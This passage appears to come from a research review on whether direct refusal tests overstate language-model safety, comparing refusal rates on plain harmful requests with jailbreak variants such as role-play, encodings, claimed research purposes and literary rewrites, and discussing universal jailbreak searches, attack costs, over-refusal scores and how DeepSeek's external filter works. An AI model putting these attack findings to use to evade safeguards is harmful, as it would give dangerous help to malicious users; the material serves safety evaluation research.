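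Role-play changed compliance by 8 points or less for five of the models, but it raised Vicuna's by 19 points and Mistral's and OpenChat's by about 30, which brought those two close to 100%. Mistral already fulfilled 67% of the direct prompts, so role-play could add at most 33 points. A small increase can therefore mean either that a model still refuses under role-play or that it already complied with most direct prompts, and the direct compliance rate is needed to tell which.

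The encodings lowered compliance in 30 of 32 combinations of model and encoding, and Mistral's rate fell from 67% to between 0% and 2%. Most of the models could not read the encoded text and often produced nonsense, which the judge counted as refusal, so the drop does not show that encoding a request makes Mistral safer. Only GPT-4o, the most capable of the eight, complied more, and it did so on two of the four encodings. Less widely spoken languages had a similar effect. Vicuna, Mistral and OpenChat struggled with Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi and complied less, while GPT-3.5, Gemma and the Llama 3 models handled them better and complied 20 to 60 percentage points more.

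These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The pattern probably still matters, because a newer model that can read an encoding lacks the accidental protection of an older model that couldn't. Xie and colleagues focused on ordinary malicious users, who might rephrase a request but wouldn't run a program to search for a weakness. They left ready-made attack templates and automated attacks for later work.

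### Controls

One control is to send harmless requests in the same form as the harmful ones. If a model refuses an encoded request for a soup recipe, it is reacting to the encoding, so its refusal of an encoded request for a weapon isn't good evidence that it judged the request harmful. Refusals of harmful requests are much stronger evidence when the model also answers the harmless ones properly.

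Testers can also use the harmless requests to check that the model can read the variant, by encoding simple questions with known answers and counting how many the model gets right. Checking each harmful request is better still, for example by asking the model in a separate conversation to classify the topic of the encoded text. Without such a check, testers can't tell a refusal from a failure to understand.

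The rewritten request must also ask for the same thing as the original. Translation can blur a technical term, and a story can turn a request for instructions into a request for a scene. The model may also stray from the task, as when Nguyen and colleagues' translated requests produced answers that only translated the request back. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores every answer for relevance to the original goal. An answer does not count as a success if it gives harmful help with something else, or if the variant it responds to has simplified the goal too much.

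The problem is harder with stated-purpose variants, because a new reason can make a request acceptable. Asking how to buy a gun is ordinary unless the user has stated a harmful purpose. Timm and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI used a DeepSeek model to generate 180 requests whose harm lies in the technical content itself. Two outside experts rated each request, partly on whether someone could make it sound harmless without changing its substance. The experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous procedures overlap with industrial ones.

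The researchers also had each model classify the plain requests as harmful or harmless, and the models classified nearly all of them as harmful. This rules out the objection that a model complied because its developer sees nothing wrong with the request. It doesn't show that the model can still detect the harm in a disguised request, and a variant may work because the model fails to detect it.

Changing one thing at a time is especially difficult with language, because a translated request often keeps its original setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) varies language and setting separately. It compares English with Korean and an American setting with a Korean one across 1,235 tasks, each with a harmless counterpart. In the results on Scale AI's *ROK-FORTRESS* page, measured risk was consistently lower in Korean than in English, but for many models a Korean setting partly offset that reduction, which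 a test that only translated its prompts would have missed.

### Where variants come from

The easiest way to build variants is to insert each request into a fixed template. DeepSeek used 2,232 templates to test R1. Templates are easy to reuse and give every model the same test, but they become outdated quickly, and a model that resists an old one may have learned to resist only that template. Timm and colleagues expect word-for-word copies of public prompts to be less effective because developers patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuild the underlying idea in new words.

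Another model can also rewrite each request. This produces more natural and varied prompts with little effort, and it suits changes of style or persuasion, where one frame would not fit every request. But the rewriting model may refuse the task, soften the request or drop a detail, so checking that the meaning is unchanged matters most here.

Prompts written by experts take longer to produce but are usually better. For *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experienced red-teamers, who probe systems for weaknesses, tried out tactics on models in March and April 2025 and then wrote single prompts based on what they learned. A second expert reviewed each prompt. The public set has 500 prompts covering weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activity.

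Each harmful prompt has a harmless partner on a similar topic. For example, one harmful prompt builds on a famous 1950 robbery in Boston, and its partner asks only for an account of the robbery. The partners are not disguised, so they can show whether a model refuses whole topics, but not whether it refuses anything written in an unusual form.

FORTRESS reports an average risk score and an over-refusal score, and lower is better for both. For the risk score, three judge models answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it names specific materials. The response's score is the share of questions to which at least two judges answer "yes", and the model's score is the mean over all prompts. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts, paired with the harmful ones, that the model refuses.

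| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.05 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | 14.09 | 21.80 |

R1 had the highest risk score of the 26 models in the study. It also ranked last on Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds about 500 unpublished prompts, with a risk score of 74.4. The paper's results table gives R1's over-refusal score as 0.60, which is three prompts in 500. The abstract gives it as 0.06, but that would be less than one prompt.

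The risk score averages how harmful the answers were, rather than counting how many were unsafe. A score of 50 could mean that half the answers were as harmful as possible and the rest were harmless, or that every answer was half as harmful as possible. FORTRESS also has no plain versions of its prompts, so it doesn't measure the gap between plain and skilled requests. R1's score of 78 shows that it gave a great deal of harmful detail in response to skilled prompts, but we can't tell how much of that detail a user could have got by asking plainly.

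Experts keep the prompts that work on the models they practice on, which can make those models look less safe than others. Knight and colleagues practiced about a fifth of their prompts on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a group of other developers. They did not practice on any of the five open-weight models in the table. If this bias affected R1's score, it probably made R1 look safer.

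The most demanding source is a search adapted to each model. A program sends a prompt, examines the response, changes the prompt and tries again until something works. With an open-weight model, it can also use the model's internal calculations, which give much more information than the response alone. Adapted searches can succeed where fixed prompts stop working, but they require far more resources, and each model ends up with a different test. Timm and colleagues leave them out of their leaderboard because of the resources required. Their method instead searches the same large pool of ready-made combinations for every model.

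### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The pool comes from 67 techniques, most of which Timm and colleagues adapted from papers, code repositories and online communities. These techniques have more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. In July 2026, the researchers tried all 1,500 on the flagship models of four companies, using 360 harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

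To save money, Timm and colleagues tested combinations in three stages. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. They call a combination that passes all three stages a universal jailbreak, because an attacker could reuse it for nearly any request in that domain.

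| Model | Successes from 1,000 random combinations | Successes from 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a success by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of successes. This makes a model look cheap to defeat if its 63 successes are really one idea with small changes. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what an attacker would spend to find a first success:

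cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before a success × attempts per combination

The estimate is higher when the successful combinations share most of their techniques. The second method puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in four of the domains. In biology, random search found nothing for either model. Both methods rank the models the same way, but their dollar figures can differ a lot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the second method gives $206.

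For the two models without a success, the estimated cost would be infinite, so Timm and colleagues report a lower bound. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a success rate that low. A search at that rate would cost roughly $14,200, which is the lower bound. It applies only to this pool of combinations, and a different kind of attack could be cheaper.

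The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. In a check against 600 human labels, the automated judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If they missed successes at the same rate for every combination, one that actually worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and miss the threshold. Hundreds of combinations still met it, so the misses must be uneven, but others that should have passed probably did not.

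All the models on the leaderboard are closed, and the test covers their providers' filters as well as their safety tuning. Claude Fable 5's service blocked every direct request before the model wrote anything. A downloaded model has no such filter, and no provider is watching for hundreds of failed attempts. The same measure would work for open-weight models if the price of computing time replaced the provider's fees, but FAR.AI's dollar figures don't apply to them.

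### Several rates from one set of answers

Suppose that a tester sends a model 200 direct prompts and three variants of each. The numbers are invented.

| Form | Unsafe answers | Unsafe-answer rate | 95% interval | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8 | 4% | 2.0–7.7% | |
| Role-play | 50 | 25% | 19.5–31.4% | 21 points |
| Stated purpose | 40 | 20% | 15.0–26.1% | 16 points |
| Encoded | 20 | 10% | 6.6–14.9% | 6 points |

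The intervals allow for the fact that another 200 requests of the same type would give somewhat different results. They use Wilson's formula, where p is the measured rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when failures are rare. With no unsafe answers among 200, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to be safe. Wilson's formula gives 0% to 1.9%. Neither formula accounts for a judge's mistakes or for differences between the test requests and what real users ask.

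The gap between the two failure rates has its own interval, which depends on how many requests failed in both tests. If six of the eight direct failures also failed in role-play, then 44 requests failed only in role-play and two failed only when asked directly. The gap is (44 − 2) ÷ 200, or 21 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 27. So role-play made a real difference for this model, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

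The direct rate of 4% is the right estimate for a user who asks once, in plain words. For someone who picks one of the three variants at random, the average over the variants is the better estimate, at 18.3% (110 unsafe answers out of 600). That average depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. Adding ten more encodings that the model can't read would lower it without making the model any safer.

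The worst-variant rate is 25%, from role-play, and it applies to a user who already knows which single variant works best. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, reports this kind of rate for the most effective public variant it tried. The highest of many measured rates tends to be slightly too high because luck partly determines which variant comes first. Retesting that variant on new requests corrects for this.

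Suppose that 78 of the 200 requests get harmful help in at least one variant. The any-variant rate is then 39%, which applies to a user who will try all three variants. The separate rates only place it between 25%, if the same requests failed every time, and 55%, if no request failed twice. Knight and colleagues make a similar calculation across 26 models. If an attacker could take the most harmful response to each FORTRESS prompt, the average risk score would be 89, only 11 points higher than for R1 alone.

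If the model could read only 80 of the 200 encoded requests, its 20 unsafe answers are 10% of all the requests but 25% of the ones it understood. The 10% figure is the right measure of the risk from this encoding today, while the 25% figure better indicates whether the model still refuses encoded requests when it understands them, and perhaps what a more capable successor would do. The 25% figure is less precise, with an interval of 17% to 35%, and the 80 readable requests may be shorter or simpler than the rest.

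### Repeated tries

Few determined users stop after one attempt. If each try has a 4% chance of getting harmful help and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.04)¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

or about 46%. By this calculation, a model that refuses 96% of the time would fail nearly half the time against modest persistence.

The 4% is an average over different requests, so repeated tries at the same request are not independent. Suppose the model always helps with the same eight requests and never with the other 192. Then 15 tries at each request still succeed on only 4% of requests. The 46% is correct only if each of the 200 requests has a 4% chance on every try, and most models will fall somewhere between these extremes. At a temperature of zero, the model should give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating it adds almost nothing. A user who rewords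 each attempt after reading the last refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

Timm and colleagues' direct baseline suggests that the chance of a harmful answer varies a great deal between requests. They sent each of the 360 plain requests to each model ten times and counted a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. Grok 4.5 failed on 15 requests, all from the 180 that use technical language rather than the 180 that state a harmful aim openly, so a single probability would not describe either group.

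The number of tries can also distort a comparison between direct prompts and variants. In the invented example, the model has three chances to fail on each request under the any-variant rate but only one under the direct rate. Three independent tries at a 4% failure rate would produce at least one failure on 11.5% of requests, even with the wording unchanged. A fair test would repeat each direct prompt three times and compare the share of requests with at least one failure to the 39%.

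## Do direct tests overstate safety? The argument and the objections

A model can refuse nearly every plain harmful request and still be easy to misuse. The argument that direct tests overstate safety has four premises:

1. Direct tests use openly harmful wording.
2. A variant can drop that wording and still ask for the same thing.
3. Models give harmful help more often on variants than on direct prompts.
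4. People who want harmful help will use wording like that of the variants.

If all four premises are true, a direct refusal rate makes a model look safer than it is in use. The last premise is about people, so tests of models can't establish it. If nearly everyone asked in plain words, a model could do badly on variants without much effect on actual misuse.

### Openly harmful wording

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench. Many of the most common phrases in the two sets make the harm explicit by naming a crime or the user's wish to avoid being caught. AdvBench is also repetitive. At one similarity threshold, only about 11% of its requests are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

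The researchers then had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the openly harmful language and sent both versions to ten models. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, from 10.6% to 79.1% on HarmBench, and from 3.5% to 88.1% on StrongREJECT's requests. GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, went from 0.5% to 87.0% on AdvBench. These figures don't isolate the effect of vocabulary, because the rewriting also moved some requests into invented settings. Golchin and Wetter work for Labelbox, a data company with a commercial interest in showing that existing test sets are poor.

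Defenders of direct tests can reply that the blunt wording is deliberate, because sets such as SimpleSafetyTests are only meant as a first screen. That is a good reason to run the tests, but not to treat a high score as an estimate of the model's general behavior. The premise that direct tests use blunt wording also fits the early public sets better than some newer ones. RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, for example, describe legitimate research and contain no openly harmful language.

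### Keeping the goal the same

A gap in refusal rates between direct requests and their variants means little if the variants change what is being requested. This is easiest to check when the questions have known answers. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test 20 open-weight models in *OffTopicEval*. They told each model to act as an assistant with one job, such as booking medical appointments, and to decline everything else. They then asked general-knowledge questions, first directly and then disguised as part of the job. A second model judged that 98.55% of the disguised questions kept the original content, and about 99% still had the same correct answer.

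Lei and colleagues write that models failed to decline 12.24% of the direct questions and 70.72% of the disguised ones. The first figure appears to be an average over only three large models. In their English results for twelve models from six families, the failure rate averages about 30% on direct questions and 74% on disguised ones, so the gap is about 44 points instead of 58. Llama 3.3 declined 69.7% of direct questions and 4.2% of disguised ones. Phi-4-mini was the only one of the twelve that declined more disguised questions than direct ones.

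The questions were harmless, so the test measures how well a model follows a rule, and only indirectly how well it withholds dangerous information. But the result counters the objection that rewording a request must change it. It also suggests that the weakness is not limited to safety tuning, because the rule here came from the system prompt.

Harmful requests that differ only in the user's stated purpose are a harder case. Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit, tested these in its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the pilot in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal. The organization graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It sent each prompt once, with no follow-up, and each prompt stated a harmful purpose, a benign one or none. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed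 to be doing research, although the technical content was the same.

One objection is that a researcher's request really is a different request. That is reasonable for some of the benchmark's topics, such as operational security, where many people have a legitimate interest. It is much less convincing for bomb-making instructions, because the model can't check the claim to be a researcher and the instructions work for anyone. The published results don't break the increase down by topic, so it is unclear how much of it comes from requests that a model should refuse whatever the reason. The 17% is also not a direct rate in the usual sense, because it is for requests that state a harmful purpose, which are blunter than requests that give no reason. Hadley doesn't report the rate for requests with no stated purpose.

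Models fully refused 57% of requests. Hedged compliance was the next most common response, at 15%, so a judge who counted every response that opened with a refusal as a refusal could have reported a rate of 72%. Two of the 27 were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 fully refused about 61%. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) also reports that refusal rates varied by topic, from around 80% for explosives to about a third for acquiring firearms.

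### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) found a much larger gap when it tested 31 models on harmful requests rewritten in literary and scholarly styles. The original requests came from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety test, and covered 15 types of harm. DeepSeek V3.2 rewrote them in five styles, and a template for each style added a matching interpretation task, so the tested models had to handle an unfamiliar style and a distracting task at once. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and each model got one prompt per item, with no follow-up.

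Three open-weight models (gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5) classified every answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. People reviewed answers that had no majority or that the process flagged as uncertain.

The unsafe-answer rate was 3.84% on the original requests and about 55% on the rewritten ones. The paper gives the second figure as 55.75% in some passages and 55.14% in others, and the gap as 51.9 or 51.3 points. The higher rate is the unweighted average of the 31 models' rates, and the lower one is probably the rate for all answers pooled. Rates for the five styles ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%.

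Among providers, the gap was smallest for Anthropic (14 points), followed by MiniMax (28.9), and largest for Moonshot (72.5). The table shows some of the models' rates for all rewritten requests and for those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Model | Weights | Unsafe answers, all rewritten requests | Unsafe answers, weapons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 9.2% | 0.0% |
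| MiniMax M2.7 | Open | 29.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Open | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 30.2% | 24.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 55.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 63.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | Open | 72.6% | 84.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 74.5% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Closed | 81.0% | 88.9% |

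Whether a model's weights are open doesn't explain the ranking. Two open-weight models did about as well as GPT-5.4, and a closed model had the highest rate of all 31. The weapons figures are rough because each model was apparently tested on only about 45 weapons requests. With a sample that small, a rate of 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 89%.

Galisai and colleagues accessed all the models through hosted services, not from downloaded weights. If a host added its own filter to an open-weight model, the downloaded version would probably do worse.

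The judging is the benchmark's main weakness. The judges saw the answer without the request and had instructions to mark doubtful answers as unsafe. They followed the same rule for the original requests, but it probably mattered more for the rewritten ones, because an essay interpreting an invented text can leave much more doubt than a plain refusal. All three judges were also among the models tested, and DeepSeek V3.2 also wrote the variants. The paper reports no human check that the rewritten requests kept their meaning.

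These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The gap would disappear only if the judges were wrong about roughly 93% of the rewritten answers they labeled unsafe. The result also doesn't depend on picking the most effective style, since even the least effective one produced nearly ten times the direct rate.

### Smaller gaps and disputed scores

The best counter-evidence comes from *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open-weight models on 264 direct prompts and on variants based on eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the direct prompts to 18.65% on the variants, a gap of only 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers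 to the variants than to the direct prompts. In MLCommons' earlier test, by contrast, all 39 models did worse under attack.

The small gap is more impressive because the researchers had kept the attack settings that worked best on three development models. Gemma 4 31B was also tested in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, where it gave unsafe answers to 68.4% of rewritten requests. The two tests used different judges, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the attacks in the MLCommons test were already well known. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train a model to refuse anything that looks like a known attack, even if the request inside it is harmless. Such a model could still fail on unfamiliar attacks despite doing well on familiar ones.

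The average also combines variants with very different effects. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time. Encodings, direct attempts to override the model's instructions, and small changes to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, barely above the direct rate. Most encodings in SORRY-Bench lowered compliance, and in DeepSeek's tests OpenAI's o1 gave unsafe answers only slightly more often on variants. So the objection is correct that some variants make models safer, or at least less useful to an attacker. The third premise holds only for some variants and most models. That is enough for a user who can try several variants to get unsafe answers, but it doesn't make every change of wording a risk.

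The direct rate was most misleading on the subjects where models had done best. Unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crimes and from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons. They fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. The direct figures are imprecise, since 1.56% is three answers out of 192, but the difference between subjects is large.

The gap between direct tests and other prompts can be specific to one developer. A small example comes from Mistral, a French company that publishes many open-weight models. Its Small and Medium models from spring 2026 refused 93% to 97% of 30 StrongREJECT requests when asked plainly, with average harm scores of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt gave the model a persona, every Mistral model tested scored between 0.45 and 0.51. Models of 8 to 26 billion parameters from other developers averaged about 0.04 with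 the same personas. With only 30 requests, the exact figures could easily be off, but the difference is too large to be chance. The newer Mistral models would have looked as safe as the others on the direct test alone.

All these rates depend on which judge scores the answers. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million answers from a small Qwen model with two safety classifiers. One labeled 4.4% of them unsafe, and the other, HarmBench's, labeled 0.3% unsafe. A disagreement of about four percentage points can't explain a gap of 50 points, but it could explain many differences between models that look safe on direct prompts.

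Maple and colleagues report that their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because such a judge would rate 37.9% of even a perfectly safe model's answers unsafe, and the overall unsafe rates were far lower. The researchers measured the errors on answers to attacks, which are harder to judge, so the figures can't be used to correct the 7.57-point gap.

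Judges can also count vague or useless text as harmful help. Golchin and Wetter guarded against this by counting an answer only if it was unsafe, served the original goal, and was practical in the real world. Their rates of 79% to 88% reflect that requirement, although GPT-5.1 both wrote the variants and judged the answers. Galisai and colleagues didn't test usefulness separately, so their rate probably includes some answers of little value. Usefulness also varies by model, and GLM-5.2's answers to variants were often less detailed. This objection is still a reason to distrust the size of a gap when the judge doesn't check for usefulness.

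Allowing more tries in one test than in the other can also distort the gap. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken such mismatches to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by giving direct prompts and variants the same number of tries. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and tested 16 open-weight models ten times on each version. A request counted as a failure if any of the ten answers was harmful. The worst form raised the failure rate by 15 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model.

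Those figures describe a persistent user who happens to use the worst form. For one small model, Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points with ten tries but 24 points with a single answer at the most predictable setting. So picking the worst form and allowing many tries exaggerate the risk from an ordinary user, but they don't account for the whole gap, at least for that model.

### Why wording changes the answer

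Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still cite. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. Refusing may mean ignoring an instruction the model has learned to follow.

The other is mismatched generalization. A model's main training run covers far more kinds of text than its safety tuning does, so the model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. For example, a model can learn to read encoded text from the main training run even if the safety examples contain none.

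Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by building attacks from them. The attacks worked on more than 96% of requests to the leading models of the time, including all 32 in a set they adapted from the developers' safety tests. When they reversed the instructions in one attack, GPT-4 no longer gave harmful help on any request in the set. This suggests that the attack worked because its instructions conflicted with refusal, not just because it added text.

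Hadley explains the counter-terrorism results in the same way. He argues in CTC Sentinel that a claim to be doing research creates a conflict between helping legitimate researchers and refusing malicious users. This explanation fits the increase from 17% to 42%, but the benchmark didn't test it separately. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark can't separate the two causes either, because each variant combined an unfamiliar style with a competing task.

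Klerings and colleagues provide stronger evidence for mismatched generalization because they changed the training data. They found that commands made up 59% to 87% of the prompts they classified in three public training datasets, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with safety examples written only as commands. The model refused every harmful command in the test, but it gave harmful help on 85% of requests in one other grammatical form. When they wrote the safety examples in a mix of forms, that rate fell to 8%.

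The worst case fell from 85% to 23%, not to 8% as they describe it, because the failure rate on plain commands rose from 0% to 23%. Varied training data greatly reduced the gap but made responses to direct prompts somewhat less safe. More safety examples might prevent this, since they made up only 1% of the training data.

Later research has also changed the 2023 account by Wei and colleagues, who suggested that a model responds to a request in an unfamiliar form without considering safety. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's internal signal for harm is distinct from its signal for refusing. Some variants of a request weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. *HARC* (2026) found this separation in five model families.

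The grammar experiments support the same conclusion. Klerings and colleagues used the models' internal activity to classify requests as harmful or harmless, and the accuracy stayed at about 70% when the grammatical form changed. That accuracy is modest, since guessing would be right half the time, but the refusal rate changed far more. When they strengthened an internal feature associated with commands in Gemma 2 2B, the model refused every harmful non-command request it had previously answered. Strengthening random features had this effect only 18% of the time.

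Safety tuning therefore seems able to teach a model to refuse in response to a narrow set of cues, even when the model can detect harm more broadly. Hedged compliance, in which a model warns of the danger but helps anyway, outwardly resembles this failure. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) cautions that these findings don't directly show how models handle requests for unethical research, where harm may be harder to recognize.

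### Test prompts in the training data

A third possible cause is that developers train models on the same public prompts that testers use. A model could then refuse those prompts because it was trained on them, which would lower its direct unsafe-answer rate without making it much safer on new requests.

*PsychoSafe* (2026) documents a case of such overlap. The researchers trained a model to refuse in a more psychologically informed way and tested it on SORRY-Bench. The training data and the benchmark both drew on public safety data sets, and 37 of the benchmark's 440 direct prompts were also in the training data. The tuned model refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, which were less like the training data, down from 59% before the training.

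The overlap is certain in this case, but its effect is unclear. The leaked prompts were only 8% of the test, and the poor result on XSTest could have come from training on a narrow set of topics. Golchin and Wetter offer broader but less direct evidence. They designed their rewriting method using only AdvBench and HarmBench, yet it worked on every model they tested and on StrongREJECT's requests. They infer that developers' private tests and safety tuning rely on cues like those in the public sets. But models could learn to react to such cues from any collection of blunt requests, without seeing the test prompts.

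A better check would compare how often a model refuses the public prompts with how often it refuses new direct prompts in the same blunt style and on the same subjects. If it refused the public ones much more often, memorization would be the likely reason. Leakage plausibly raises refusal rates on public prompts, but the size of the effect will remain unknown until more testers run this check. MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private partly to prevent the same problem with variants.

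### Who would use a variant?

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which an AI model assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases show that people do seek harmful help from AI models, but the organization's summary doesn't describe how they worded their requests, so it's unclear whether they used variants.

Some users may not need a variant to get harmful help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests in which simulated users planned shootings, assassinations and bombings. Hosted chatbots gave actionable help in about 75% of responses. Some of that help was ordinary information, such as a campus map, dangerous only because of what the user intends to do with it. A direct test that uses only blunt requests would miss this kind of failure, as would a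 test that only disguises those requests.

Klerings and colleagues point out that people naturally phrase requests in different ways, and that using a different grammatical form from the test's isn't always an attempt to get around a refusal. This makes the fourth premise more plausible for simple changes of wording than for elaborate literary disguises. Few people would think of rewriting a request as a work of scholarship, although someone could automate the rewriting, as Galisai and colleagues did.

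The argument is also limited for open-weight models because a determined user can download a stripped model. The two stripped models in the counter-terrorism pilot complied with nearly every request. Neither the original model's direct rate nor its rate on variants is much of a guide to what that user can get. The argument applies best to people who will reword a request but won't look for a stripped model. That group may be large, because many people use open-weight models through hosted services, and the largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has.

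A final objection is that harmful information is often public anyway. Tech Against Terrorism tested this by using software to run equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the models' answers. According to CTC Sentinel, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the public information the searches found. Nine gave accurate content that someone could act on. The objection is therefore wrong in some cases, but these counts don't measure how often, since one such answer was enough for a model to be counted. The counts may also include the two stripped models.

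The objection is stronger for milder requests, where a failed refusal may cause little extra harm because a search engine would do just as well. But this is equally true of plain and reworded requests, so it doesn't make the direct refusal rate a better guide to how often a model will refuse.

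## DeepSeek-R1 with and without its external filter

DeepSeek tested R1 on direct prompts and variants, each with and without the company's external filter. The safety report at the back of *DeepSeek-R1* therefore separates the model's own refusals from blocking by the service. On variants, the unsafe-answer rate was 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it.

### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. After each exchange, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords common in sensitive conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base model as R1. V3 checks the answer against eleven written standards and lists, by number, any that the answer breaks. The service uses that result to decide whether to retract the answer.

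The first standard instructs V3 to look for signs that the user has manipulated R1, for example through role-play or leading questions. It also counts unsafe content as a violation even if the answer includes a disclaimer. Other standards go well beyond dangerous help and forbid profanity, earthquake predictions, unverified investment tips and promises to send emails, which the assistant can't do. They also require answers to comply with local policies and laws, so the filter can block answers that many people would consider harmless.

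The external filter doesn't come with the downloaded weights. A developer could rebuild its second stage, because DeepSeek has published the review prompt and V3's weights, but V3 has 671 billion parameters and is expensive to run. The safety report doesn't include the keyword list.

Because the filter reviews R1's answers after R1 has given them, a user may see text that the service later withdraws. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek's chat service and four others in March 2025. Some answers appeared in part or in full before an error message replaced them. DeepSeek's service also blocked some questions on arrival, a step missing from the company's description of its filter. The study's 80 queries covered topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive, and the services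 may handle requests for dangerous help differently. Still, some of the "rejections" in DeepSeek's results could be answers that a real user would have had time to read.

### Direct questions and templates

For the direct test, DeepSeek wrote 560 questions in Chinese, 20 on each of 28 subjects, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 prompts. The subjects fall under discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics. The ethics group includes marriage and family life, so an answer counted as unsafe isn't always dangerous.

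A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 labeled each answer as unsafe, safe or rejected. DeepSeek ranks rejections above unsafe answers but below safe ones, because a rejection gives the user no guidance about the risk. In a sample, more than 95% of GPT-4o's labels matched human labels.

To make the variants, DeepSeek collected 2,232 templates designed to defeat refusals and randomly combined them with the same questions. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers. The last column is the share left after subtracting unsafe answers and rejections.

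| Model | Unsafe, direct | Unsafe, variants | Gap | Rejected, direct | Rejected, variants | Safe, variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2 | 85.9 | +60.7 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | −4.2 | 27.3 | 87.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6 | 36.4 | +18.8 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 54.7 |
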